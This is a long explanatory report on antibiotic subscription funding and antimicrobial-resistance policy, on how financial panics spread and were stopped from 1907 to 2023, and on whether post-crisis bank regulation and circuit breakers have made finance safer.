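Under a subscription, a health service pays a company a fixed annual sum for access to a new antibiotic, however much of it doctors use. This removes the conflict between selling the drug and keeping it in reserve. For example, a company that needs £10 million a year from one country would have to sell 10,000 courses at £1,000 each. With a £10 million subscription, it earns the same however many courses doctors prescribe, so it has no reason to promote the drug. The health service can hold the drug back without making future ones less profitable.

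The National Health Service in England began paying for two antibiotics in this way in 2022, at up to £10 million a year each, and has since opened the scheme to more drugs. The payment depends on a drug's assessed value to the whole health service, including the value of having it in reserve. The Public Accounts Committee calls the model "world-leading".

It is still unknown whether the British scheme will lead to new antibiotics. The first two drugs it paid for were already on the market, so the payments could not have influenced the decision to develop them. A new antibiotic often takes more than ten years to develop, so a scheme that began in 2022 cannot be expected to have produced one by 2026. Britain is also a small part of the world market, and its payments alone would not make most antibiotics profitable. Other countries get the drugs even if only Britain pays, so funding them is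 a collective-action problem between governments.

### International commitments

Most countries now have a national action plan on resistance, but only about 10% of these plans have adequate funding, according to a draft agreement for a ministerial conference in Nigeria in December 2026, reported in Fletcher's *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (2026). Lack of money is not the only difficulty. Britain spent over £560 million on its programme between 2020 and 2024 but met only one of the five domestic targets in its plan, the one for antibiotics in farm animals. Its internal records listed seven of 128 commitments as implemented. The UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) describes resistance as continuing to worsen.

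In September 2024 the members of the United Nations declared they would reduce deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% from their 2019 level by 2030. They also set a goal that at least 70% of the antibiotics people use should come from the group WHO recommends as first choices. An early draft included a 30% cut in antibiotic use in farming, but the final text includes only a meaningful reduction. Two years later, Fletcher writes that action is lagging far behind and that budget cuts have weakened the responsible UN agencies. She also cites an August 2026 study that found persistent overuse in 72% of the countries and territories with data.

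The declaration also called for an independent panel to assess the evidence. The UN's health, food and environment agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health launched it at the conference in Abuja on 7 December 2026. It will have 30 experts on resistance in people, animals, plants and the environment, according to CIDRAP's *New AMR scientific panel aims to turn evidence into action*.

The ozone treaty's expert panels advised governments on tightening limits that were already binding, but the 2024 declaration contains no binding limits. A government that ignores the new panel's advice faces no penalty, and no trade restrictions give it a reason to join the governments that follow the advice.

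### Local successes and the global trend

Resistance has kept rising across much of the world through two decades of these measures. Resistance from elsewhere can also undermine local gains. The Public Accounts Committee warns that resistant bacteria can reach Britain through travellers, animals and animal products. In Denmark, fewer than 5% of samples of home-produced chicken in 2024 had *E. coli* resistant to an important group of cephalosporins. The share in imported chicken had risen by 21 percentage points since the previous survey, though perhaps only because the meat came from different countries than before.

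The usual reply is that resistance would have been worse without the measures. This is convincing for some places. In China, the *mcr-1* gene was spreading quickly until farmers began to withdraw colistin, and there is no other obvious reason for it to decline when it did. For the world as a whole, the reply is close to untestable at present. Researchers could simulate an atmosphere with ever more CFCs because they knew the chemistry, but nobody can predict which resistance genes would have appeared in which bacteria, so any rise in global resistance is compatible with the claim that it would otherwise have been larger.

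Several local efforts are therefore graded "reversed" on the four-grade scale. The clearest cases are colistin resistance in China up to 2019 and vancomycin resistance in Danish chickens. MRSA bloodstream infections in English hospitals and multidrug resistance in British livestock probably belong with them, though the cause of those declines is less certain. The English letters and Strama are graded "not redirected" because the grade applies to resistance, and nobody has shown that either programme reduced it. Resistance worldwide is also "not redirected". Its rise may have slowed, but researchers would need comparable data from countries with and without these measures to show that, and many countries without them test too few patients to provide it.

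## How does a financial panic spread, and what has stopped one?

Panics spread because banks owe each other money, hold similar assets and depend on depositors who can withdraw their money at any time. The panics of 1907, 1933, 2008, March 2020 and March 2023 eased after institutions with enough money, usually central banks and governments, lent heavily or promised to cover losses. Small or late rescues did much less. Some evidence suggests that rescues also encourage banks to take more risk.

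### Unpaid debts and forced sales

*Contagion* is the spread of financial distress from one institution or market to others. Its simplest channel is an unpaid debt. Suppose firm A owes B 100, and B owes C 100. A has assets worth 60, and B has assets worth 20 besides what A owes it. A can pay B only 60, so B has 80 and pays all of it to C, which loses 20. If A had paid in full, B would have had 120, enough to cover its debt of 100.

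Real debts often run in circles. If C also owed money to A, A's payment would depend on C's, which depends on B's, which depends on A's. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one. One can find it by assuming that everyone pays in full, reducing the payments of those who cannot, and repeating the reduction until nobody else defaults.

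The same arithmetic shows what a rescue would achieve.

| Rescue | A pays B | B pays C | Left for B's owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 given to B | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 given to A | 100 | 100 | 20 |

Giving 20 to B stops the losses there, although A still defaults. Giving 40 to A prevents both defaults but costs twice as much, and the extra 20 ends up with B's owners. Choosing between these rescues requires knowing who owes what to whom, which is often unclear in a panic.

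The example assumes that B can sell its assets at full value. If B had to sell them in a hurry at half price, it would raise only 10 and C would lose 30. Forced sales also push down the market price, which hurts every other firm that owns the same assets, even if it has never dealt with A or B.

### When links between banks help

Debts between banks can spread one bank's loss so thinly that every bank survives, or can cause them all to fail. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that owe each other money but must first pay outside creditors, such as depositors. Suppose ten such banks owe each other large sums, and each has 5 to spare after paying its outside creditors. One then suffers a loss. The table shows how many banks default under three patterns of debt.

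| Loss at one bank | Ring: each bank owes only its neighbour | Each bank owes all nine others equally | Two separate groups of five, equally linked inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

When the loss is 30, the first bank absorbs 5 and passes on 25. If it owes all nine others equally, each loses about 2.8 and survives. In the ring, its neighbour takes the whole 25, absorbs 5 and passes on 20. The chain continues until five banks have failed. But a loss of 60 is more than the 50 the ten banks can absorb together, so sharing it equally ruins every bank. Splitting the system into two groups then saves half the banks, and the failed banks' outside creditors bear more of the loss.

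In the model, dense links are safest for losses smaller than the system's total spare money and among the most dangerous for larger ones. The banks in the model are all the same size, and real regulators don't know in advance how large the next loss will be.

### Why a run can be rational

A bank can also collapse even if it owes other banks nothing, because it lends for years but lets depositors withdraw at any time. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explained why people want such banks and why sound ones can still fail.

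Here is a version of their model with invented numbers. A hundred people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank invests the money in projects that double it after two years but return only the original sum if the bank ends them after one. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money after a year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. To insure depositors against needing their money early, the bank pays $120 to anyone who withdraws after a year. Those who wait share whatever the remaining projects return.

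| People who withdraw after one year | Payment to each person who waits |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | $187 |
| 50 | $160 |
| 67 | $119 |
| 75 | $80 |
| 84 or more | Nothing |

If depositors expect only 25 withdrawals, those who can wait do better waiting. If they expect 67 or more, they do better taking the $120. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can pay only 83 people in full. It is therefore rational to withdraw if you expect a run, and the bank has two stable outcomes, as in other coordination problems. The bank could rule out runs by paying early withdrawers only $100, but then depositors would do just as well investing in the projects themselves.

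In this model, anything that makes people expect a run can cause one, even if it has no bearing on the bank's health. Real runs often begin with bad news about some institutions and spread because depositors don't know which others are exposed. In New York in 1907, for example, a financial scandal led to runs on trust companies, which took deposits much as banks did. Frydman and Hilt, in *The Panic of 1907*, found that depositors ran partly because they mistakenly feared their own trust company was caught up in the scandal.

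### The emergency levers

A *lender of last resort* is an institution, usually a central bank, that lends to solvent banks in a panic when nobody else will. The journalist Walter Bagehot set out the classic rule for such a lender in *Lombard Street* (1873), which is that it should lend freely, at a high interest rate and against good collateral. Banks can then pay their depositors without selling assets cheaply. The high rate discourages banks that could borrow elsewhere, and the collateral protects the lender. The lender may have only hours to judge whether a bank is solvent.

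Deposit insurance removes the reason to run on a bank. If the government promises to cover every deposit, depositors who don't need their money yet have nothing to gain by withdrawing it, whatever they expect others to do. In Diamond and Dybvig's basic model, the government never has to pay if people believe the promise. A government can make the promise believable because it can raise taxes, whereas a private insurer would need enormous reserves. Diamond and Dybvig consider a lender of last resort less reliable when banks' investments are risky, because depositors may doubt that it will choose to lend.

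Governments can also *guarantee* other debts, such as bank bonds, and often do so during a panic. *Currency swap lines* address shortages of foreign currency. A European bank that has borrowed dollars may suddenly need more of them, but the European Central Bank cannot create dollars. Under a swap line, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), gives the European Central Bank dollars in exchange for euros, and the two reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. The European Central Bank lends the dollars to European banks and bears the loss if they don't repay.

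A bank can also defend itself by suspending withdrawals. In the example above, a bank that announced it would pay only the first 25 people would give nobody else a reason to run. But if 30 people turned out to need their money, five would have to go without.

### 1907: a lender for members only

On 16 October 1907, two speculators failed in an attempt to corner the shares of a copper company, and depositors ran on the banks linked to them. The New York Clearing House, an association of the city's main banks, examined those banks, lent to them, forced the speculators out and declared the banks solvent, after which the runs on them stopped.

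Trust companies held nearly a third of New York's deposits but did not belong to the Clearing House. They had turned down membership in 1903, mainly because they would have had to hold cash worth 10% of deposits, according to Tallman's *The Panic of 1907* (2012). When the Knickerbocker Trust faced a run, the Clearing House refused to help. The banker J.P. Morgan sent an expert to examine the trust's books, but the expert could not establish in time whether it was solvent, so Morgan refused too. On 22 October the Knickerbocker paid out $8 million in about three hours and closed.

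Runs then spread to other trusts. Tallman and Moen report in *Lessons from the Panic of 1907* that the Trust Company of America lost $47.5 million of its roughly $60 million in deposits within two weeks. To raise cash, trusts sold railway bonds and demanded repayment of their loans to stockbrokers. The annual interest rate on overnight loans to brokers jumped from 9.5% to 70% on the day the Knickerbocker closed and reached 100% two days later.

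Morgan persuaded banks to offer $25 million to the stock exchange. The US Treasury placed between $54 million and $64 million in national banks across the country, as Financial History (2023) reports, but it had nearly exhausted its spare funds by 25 October. The next day the Clearing House began issuing loan certificates, which its members used to pay each other, leaving their cash for depositors. The amount outstanding peaked at $88 million in December, according to *United States*, Runkel's (2022) case study of the Clearing House's response. The banks also limited cash withdrawals. Cash became worth more than the same sum in a bank account, and this premium drew in gold from abroad.

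Tallman and Moen date the easing of the panic to early November, when Morgan got the trusts to support a $25 million loan to the weakest of them and to form a group to help others. Their later account, *The Panic of 1907*, gives more weight to the gold imports. The rescue and the imports overlapped, so their timing cannot show which mattered more. Chicago's trust companies, which belonged to the local clearing house, remained relatively stable. They may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that access to a lender mattered.

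The delay did economic damage. Deposits in New York's trust companies fell by 36% between August and December, while those in its national banks rose by 6%. American industrial output fell by about 17% in 1908, although a recession had begun before the panic.

### 1933: closing every bank

On 14 February 1933, Michigan's governor closed all the state's banks to prevent one in Detroit from failing. People elsewhere took this as proof that banks were unsafe. In the four weeks to 8 March, cash held by the public rose by $1.78 billion, or more than 30%, and every state closed or restricted its banks.

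President Franklin Roosevelt closed the whole banking system from 6 March. Three days later, Congress passed an emergency law that let the Fed issue new currency against almost any bank asset. Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio on 12 March, and banks that the Treasury considered sound began to reopen the next day. On 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure, the Dow Jones share index rose by 15.34%. By the end of the month, people had returned $1.18 billion of the cash they had withdrawn.

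*Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) argues that Roosevelt had in effect guaranteed every deposit in the reopened banks. A new law let the Fed supply them with unlimited cash, and Roosevelt had privately promised to ask Congress to cover any losses the Fed made as a result. Bankers quoted in the *New York Times* described the law as a moral guarantee, though not an official one. Other historians give more credit to Roosevelt's skill as a speaker. Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore instead attribute the recovery in share prices that year to the dollar's fall and Roosevelt's inflationary policies, but they overlook the jump in prices on 15 March.

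*Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened early than at comparable or stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later. If depositors had fully trusted a guarantee of every reopened bank, the order should have mattered little. The guarantee may have persuaded people to return their cash to the banking system, while the order of reopening influenced which banks they chose.

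The rescue left 4,215 banks, with nearly $4 billion in deposits, still closed in mid-April. Federal deposit insurance began in January 1934 with a limit of $2,500 per account. Bank suspensions fell from an average of 1,699 a year in 1930–1932 to 45 a year in 1934–1940. Insurance probably explains much of the drop, but many of the weakest banks were already gone and the economy was recovering.

### 2008: runs outside the banks

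In 2008 the runs began at investment banks, which paid for long-term assets with loans they had to renew every day or every few weeks. When lenders stopped lending to Bear Stearns in March, the Fed provided about $29 billion to support the bank's sale to JPMorgan Chase. It did not rescue Lehman Brothers, which failed on 15 September. Moen and Tallman compare Lehman to the Knickerbocker Trust, because neither firm had regular access to the lender of last resort of its time and the worst phase of each panic came after the firm collapsed.

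One money market fund had lent $785 million to Lehman, and on 16 September it announced that its $1 shares were now worth less than $1. Many people had treated such funds like bank accounts, and investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within a week. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed investors' existing balances, and withdrawals soon slowed. The Treasury never had to pay a claim under the guarantee. However, the Fed also announced on 19 September that it would lend to banks that bought assets from these funds, and it lent about $150 billion within two weeks, so the slowdown cannot be attributed to the guarantee alone.

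Banks remained reluctant to lend to each other. The premium they charged on three-month loans over expected overnight rates peaked at about 3.6 percentage points on 10 October. Over the following days, governments in Europe and the United States announced they would guarantee new bank debt and invest in banks directly. The American plan set aside $250 billion for these investments. The premium then began to fall, which suggests that banks had feared each other's insolvency as well as a shortage of cash. Lending through the Fed's swap lines peaked at about $580 billion in December.

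### March 2020 and March 2023

When the Covid-19 pandemic spread in March 2020, investors wanted cash so urgently that they sold even US government bonds, normally the safest asset in a crisis. The Fed bought well over $1 trillion of these bonds by the end of April. It also extended its swap lines to nine more central banks, making fourteen in all. Lending through these lines peaked at about $450 billion in May.

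On 23 March the Fed promised to buy company bonds as well, and later set a limit of $750 billion. The extra interest that companies paid over the government's rate began to fall almost immediately. The Fed bought none of these bonds until May and never held more than about $14 billion of them, so investors were responding to the promise, not to the purchases. But Congress approved more than $2 trillion of emergency spending in the same week, which also made companies less likely to go bankrupt.

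Three years later, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, mostly because they exceeded the limit of $250,000 per customer. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. Customers had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank.

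On 12 March the government promised to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Fed offered other banks loans against government bonds at their face value, even if the bonds were worth less. These terms were more generous than Bagehot's rule allows. By 15 March banks had borrowed a record $153 billion from the discount window, the Fed's existing facility for emergency loans.

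Withdrawals slowed at most banks but not at First Republic. It had many large uninsured deposits, and its main assets, mortgages, did not qualify for the new loans. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion there to show confidence in it, much as Morgan had organized support for the trusts in 1907. First Republic still failed on 1 May.

These panics count as "contained" on the four-grade scale because the runs stopped but banks still fund long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at once. Nobody can say exactly how each panic would have developed without help. The quick response to promises in 1933 and 2020 is stronger evidence that help worked than the slow recovery of 1907, which might have happened anyway.

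### Does rescue encourage risk?

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. A bet with an equal chance of earning or losing $10 million is worth nothing on average, but it is worth $5 million to a bank if the government covers the loss. Rescuing banks only when many fail together can be just as harmful. Diamond and Dybvig warned that banks expecting such a rescue would all take the same gamble on interest rates, because if it failed they would all be rescued together.

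The American savings and loan crisis supports this objection. In the 1980s many of these lenders were close to insolvency but could still attract insured deposits. Some made very risky property loans because their owners had little left to lose. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2002) compared 61 countries and found that banking crises were more likely in those with explicit deposit insurance, especially where institutions were weak. Part of this result could be because countries that expect trouble may be more likely to adopt insurance. According to the Cato Institute, the number of countries with deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after Diamond and Dybvig's paper.

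But banks also take large risks without insurance. New York's trust companies had neither deposit insurance nor a reliable lender of last resort in 1907, yet they held less cash and probably riskier assets than the national banks. Looser regulation allowed this. Refusing to rescue a firm also hurts people who took no part in its decisions, as the failures of the Knickerbocker and Lehman showed.

A government can reduce moral hazard by protecting depositors but not owners or managers. When SVB failed in 2023, its shareholders lost their investment and its chief executive lost his job. Regulators can also limit the risks insured banks take, for example by requiring owners to put up more of their own money.

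A study by Jaremski and colleagues found that banks that were late to reopen after the 1933 bank holiday lost ground to others for a decade, but that this had no measurable effect on how quickly their local economies recovered. Governments sometimes defend rescuing all banks by arguing that singling out weak ones would drive away their depositors and slow the recovery, an argument described in NBER's *Lessons from the Federal Bank Holiday of 1933*. The study supports the claim about depositors but not the one about recovery. A government may therefore be able to separate stronger banks from weaker ones without prolonging a slump, at least if it stops the general panic at the same time.

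Economists also disagree about whether deposit insurance should have a limit. A limit gives large depositors a reason to check how a bank uses their money, but also a reason to run. Philip Dybvig told the Olin Blog (2017) that complete insurance is better. SVB's large depositors did little to restrain the bank while its losses grew, then withdrew their money so quickly that it failed within two days. The government protected them anyway, which gave large depositors at other banks reason to expect the same, even though the official limit is still $250,000.

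## Have the safeguards built after crises made finance safer?

Large banks have nearly twice as much capital relative to their risks as they did in 2011, and there is fairly good evidence that new rules caused part of the increase. Nobody has shown that the rules made banking crises rarer. Lending has also grown outside banks, where rules are looser, and American regulators are relaxing some requirements for the largest banks.

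### Standards without legal force

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions, writes minimum standards for banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009, coordinates reforms across the whole financial system. Neither can give orders to a government. The FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) carries a notice that the board's decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations.

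Governments adopt the standards anyway, partly to keep their banks' access to foreign markets. Ethan Kapstein's history *Governing the Global Economy* (1994) describes how this began. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard, and foreign bankers feared that it would soon apply to them in New York and London. Japan, whose banks needed to operate in both cities, joined within months, and the Basel Committee adopted its first standard in 1988. The trade restrictions in the ozone treaty had a similar effect, because staying out became expensive once the biggest markets had joined.

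Peer review is a weaker incentive. The Basel Committee's members examine each other's rules and publish grades. In 2014 they rated the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU faced no penalty. The Financial Stability Board also works by recommendation. In November 2026, for example, it recommended that Türkiye strengthen its rules on crypto-assets.

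Reputation matters most to countries with no seat on the Basel Committee. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), edited by Emily Jones, found that some of them adopted complex Basel standards largely to reassure foreign investors, even where simpler rules would have suited their banks better.

### What each safeguard does

*Capital* is the funding a bank gets from its owners and never has to repay. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose two banks each have assets of 100. One has capital of 3, the other has capital of 6, and the rest of their funding is debt. Both must keep capital of at least 3% of assets, the international minimum. A bank that falls short can sell assets to repay debt.

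| Loss on assets | Capital left (started with 3) | Assets it must sell | Capital left (started with 6) | Assets it must sell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 65 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | None: the bank fails | – | 2 | 29 |

A loss of 2% forces the first bank to sell about two-thirds of what it owns, while the second can carry on as before. Capital therefore also protects other firms from the effects of forced sales.

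A second capital rule weights assets by risk, so a bank needs more capital for a business loan than for a safe government bond. Core capital must be at least 4.5% of these risk-weighted assets. Buffers add 2.5% for every bank and another 1 to 3.5% for the most important international banks.

*Liquidity requirements* are meant to protect banks against runs. A bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. A separate rule limits how far it can fund long-term loans with money that depositors and lenders could withdraw within a year.

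*Stress tests* estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. They can also calm a panic by showing investors which banks are weak. In May 2009 the Fed announced that 10 of the 19 largest American banks needed a total of $75 billion in extra capital. But a test's reliability depends on its scenario. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test in July 2010, four months before Ireland asked for an international rescue.

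*Central clearing* addresses chains of unpaid debts between firms that trade derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A clearing house stands between the two sides of every cleared contract. In the earlier example, A owed B 100 and B owed C 100. If these debts came from cleared contracts, B's two positions would cancel out, and A's default could not hurt B directly. The clearing house would cover the 40 that A failed to pay from collateral that A had posted and, if that ran out, largely from a fund that all its members pay into. Because every cleared contract depends on the clearing house, its failure would be disastrous. In 2018 the default of a single Norwegian power trader cost the other members of Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm €107 million. Clearing houses also demand more collateral when prices swing, which drains cash from firms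 during a panic.

Resolution plans are meant to let regulators close a large bank without a bailout or a panic. The largest banks must have capital and long-term debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets, so regulators can impose losses on bondholders instead of taxpayers.

### What the evaluations found

The broadest study of the new rules is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022), which used data on 377 banks. Their average core capital rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% in 2021. To separate the rules' effect from the general trend, the committee compared banks that had little capital when their governments announced the rules with banks that already had plenty. For each percentage point less capital a bank started with, its capital ratio rose by an extra 0.18 points over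 the next five years. The annual cost of insuring its debt against default also fell by an extra 0.07 points.

Weak banks might have caught up without new rules. A comparison within Japan makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because internationally active banks, which had to follow the rules, raised their capital ratios more than domestic banks that did not have to. The evidence on liquidity rules is much weaker. The committee could not link them to any improvement in market measures of banks' safety, but it had market data for at most 72 banks, and the years it studied, mostly 2011 to 2019, were calm. It found no robust evidence that the reforms reduced lending.

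The Financial Stability Board (2021) evaluated the rules for the largest banks and concluded that they had reduced systemic risk and moral hazard, with net benefits to society. But few banks had gone through the new closure procedures, so the Board had to rely on indirect evidence, such as market prices that reflect whether investors expect a bailout. The Board was also judging reforms that it had helped to design.

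Independent studies are more divided. Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers (2016) found that large banks looked no safer than before the 2008 crisis, judging by market signals such as share-price volatility and the cost of default insurance. But those signals may have understated the risk before 2008, because investors were too complacent or counted on a government rescue. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu estimated that creditors of the largest American banks considered a bailout much less likely after Lehman Brothers failed. That would make the banks' debt look riskier even if the banks were safer.

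A longer record suggests that capital does more to limit the damage from crises than to prevent them. In *Bank Capital Redux* (2021), Òscar Jordà and colleagues studied 17 advanced economies since 1870. Countries whose banks had more capital were no less likely to have a crisis, but they recovered faster. The study may understate how much capital helps prevent crises, because investors and regulators tend to demand more of it when banks take more risk.

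In March 2023, Credit Suisse became the first of the largest international banks to fail under the new system. Four days before its rescue, Swiss regulators stated that it met its capital and liquidity requirements. They then set aside the closure plan they had spent years preparing, because they trusted a state-backed merger more, and arranged a takeover by UBS. The central bank provided 168 billion francs of emergency loans, and the state provided a guarantee of up to 9 billion. Holders of one class of bonds lost about 16 billion francs, so investors did bear losses, and the failure did not spread.

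### How often banking crises happen

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. An episode counts if the banking system is in serious distress and the government intervenes heavily, for example by nationalizing banks or guaranteeing their debts. Very large losses are enough on their own. Grouping the list by starting date gives the following totals.

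| Period | Crises that began |
| --- | --- |
| 1970–1979 | 3 |
| 1980–1989 | 40 |
| 1990–1999 | 74 |
| 2000–2009 | 30, of which 25 in 2007–2009 |
| 2010–2019 | 15 |
| 2020–2025 | 2, both borderline |

The decline since 2009 is encouraging, but quiet years prove little. No crisis on the list began between 2004 and 2006, just before the worst crisis in decades. Many of the crises of the 1990s followed the collapse of the Soviet Union or the Asian currency panic, so the drop after 2000 also has causes unrelated to bank rules. Most of the crises since 2010 occurred in poorer countries, often after oil prices fell, while the Basel standards mainly target large international banks.

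The pandemic was a severe test, but no wave of bank failures followed. Laeven and Valencia credit both the reforms and unprecedented support from governments and central banks. The Basel Committee could not separate their effects either, which is one reason its study of lending during the pandemic was inconclusive, according to BIS's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards*.

The count also depends on the thresholds. Credit Suisse is missing from the list partly because emergency lending reached 4.5% of the Swiss banking system's liabilities, just below the 5% cutoff.

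### Lending outside the banks

Stricter rules for banks give borrowers and investors a reason to go elsewhere. Non-bank institutions, such as investment funds, insurers and pension funds, held 51% of the world's financial assets in 2024, according to the Financial Stability Board (2025). Their assets grew by 9.4% that year, twice as fast as banks' assets. But their share was about the same before the pandemic, and much of it belongs to pension funds and insurers that face little risk of a run.

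*Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak and colleagues, 2018) found that non-banks nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015, and gained most where banks faced the tightest constraints. The paper's model attributes about 60% of the growth to regulation and about 30% to better technology. The Financial Stability Board also concluded in 2021 that its reforms may have shifted risk to non-banks.

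The shift isn't necessarily harmful. A fund that locks up investors' money for ten years cannot suffer the kind of run that threatens a bank making the same loans with deposits. But non-banks can still be forced to sell assets. In September 2022 British pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds had to sell them as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds.

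Regulators currently worry most about *private credit*, loans that investment funds make directly to companies. European Union supervisors named it a key vulnerability in autumn 2026, according to the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026). *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, saw no additional risk to the financial system for now but wanted more information about this opaque market. The FSB describes regulators' data on private credit as severely limited, so neither view rests on good measurements.

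The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) adds that hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily to make similar trades, and that their selling contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs, though spillovers to other markets were limited. It also warns that AI investment is financed in increasingly complex and circular ways, creating links between firms that could spread losses.

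### Loosening the rules

American regulators planned in 2023 to raise capital requirements for large banks but withdrew the plan in March 2026, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) from the R Street Institute, a think tank that supports the change. *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that the replacement would cut those requirements by about 5%, while an earlier version might have raised them by 20%. The Fed expects to finish the rules by the end of the year. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, argues that this will help banks plan, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

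The Fed has also changed its stress tests. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 to invite public comment on the scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years. This openness lets outsiders find mistakes in the models, but it also helps banks choose assets that look safe in the test, much as Stockholm's drivers bought cars exempt from the congestion charge.

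In an earlier round of loosening in 2019, the Fed exempted many mid-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, from the 30-day liquidity rule. In its review after the bank failed in 2023, the Fed calculated that under the old rule the bank would have been about 17% short of the required liquid assets that February. The shortfall would have been an early warning, but it probably would not have saved the bank from such a fast run.

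### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Some crashes are over before a central bank can act. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

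Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and offers to buy had become scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, which follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while a similar one earlier that year, in which traders and programs took account of the price, had taken more than five hours.

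The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. At 2:41 they began to sell what they had bought, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. These trades raised the volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster. For instance, if traders pass the same contracts around until volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 a minute, a program set to sell 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 to 4,500 a minute, although no new buyer has arrived. The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

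At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many firms' programs had stopped trading because the prices looked wrong, and for some shares the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used, such as bids of one cent. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, briefly fell from about $40 to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled all trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, more than 20,000 in total.

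Each program followed its owner's instructions, and the crash came from the way the programs reacted to each other. The importance of the mutual fund's order is disputed. The exchange pointed out that it made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in the futures. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every trade and found that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the previous three days, which suggests that their usual trading could not absorb such a large sale. American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large fake sell orders that day. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, but he had switched off his order-placing program before the steepest fall. Eric Aldrich and colleagues (2017) considered it highly unlikely that those orders caused the crash.

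### Do circuit breakers work?

A *circuit breaker* halts trading after a sharp move, so people can check whether prices make sense and buyers have time to return. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, but the fall in 2010 did not reach the 10% needed to trigger one. Regulators then lowered the first threshold to 7% and added price bands for individual shares, which block trades at prices too far from the recent average.

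The five-second pause of 2010 is the most striking evidence for trading halts, because prices began to recover almost at once. But it is a single case, and buyers might have returned at such low prices anyway. In March 2020 the market-wide circuit breaker halted American share trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but on 12 and 16 March shares ended the day well below the level at which trading had stopped.

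The main objection to trading halts is that traders rush to sell when they expect one, which makes it more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that this "magnet effect" can occur even when all traders are rational. It seems to have happened in China in January 2016. From 4 January, a fall of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes and a fall of 7% ended it for the day. The market reached both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when it fell from the first limit to the second within a minute or two of reopening. The government suspended the system that night. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, but the two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

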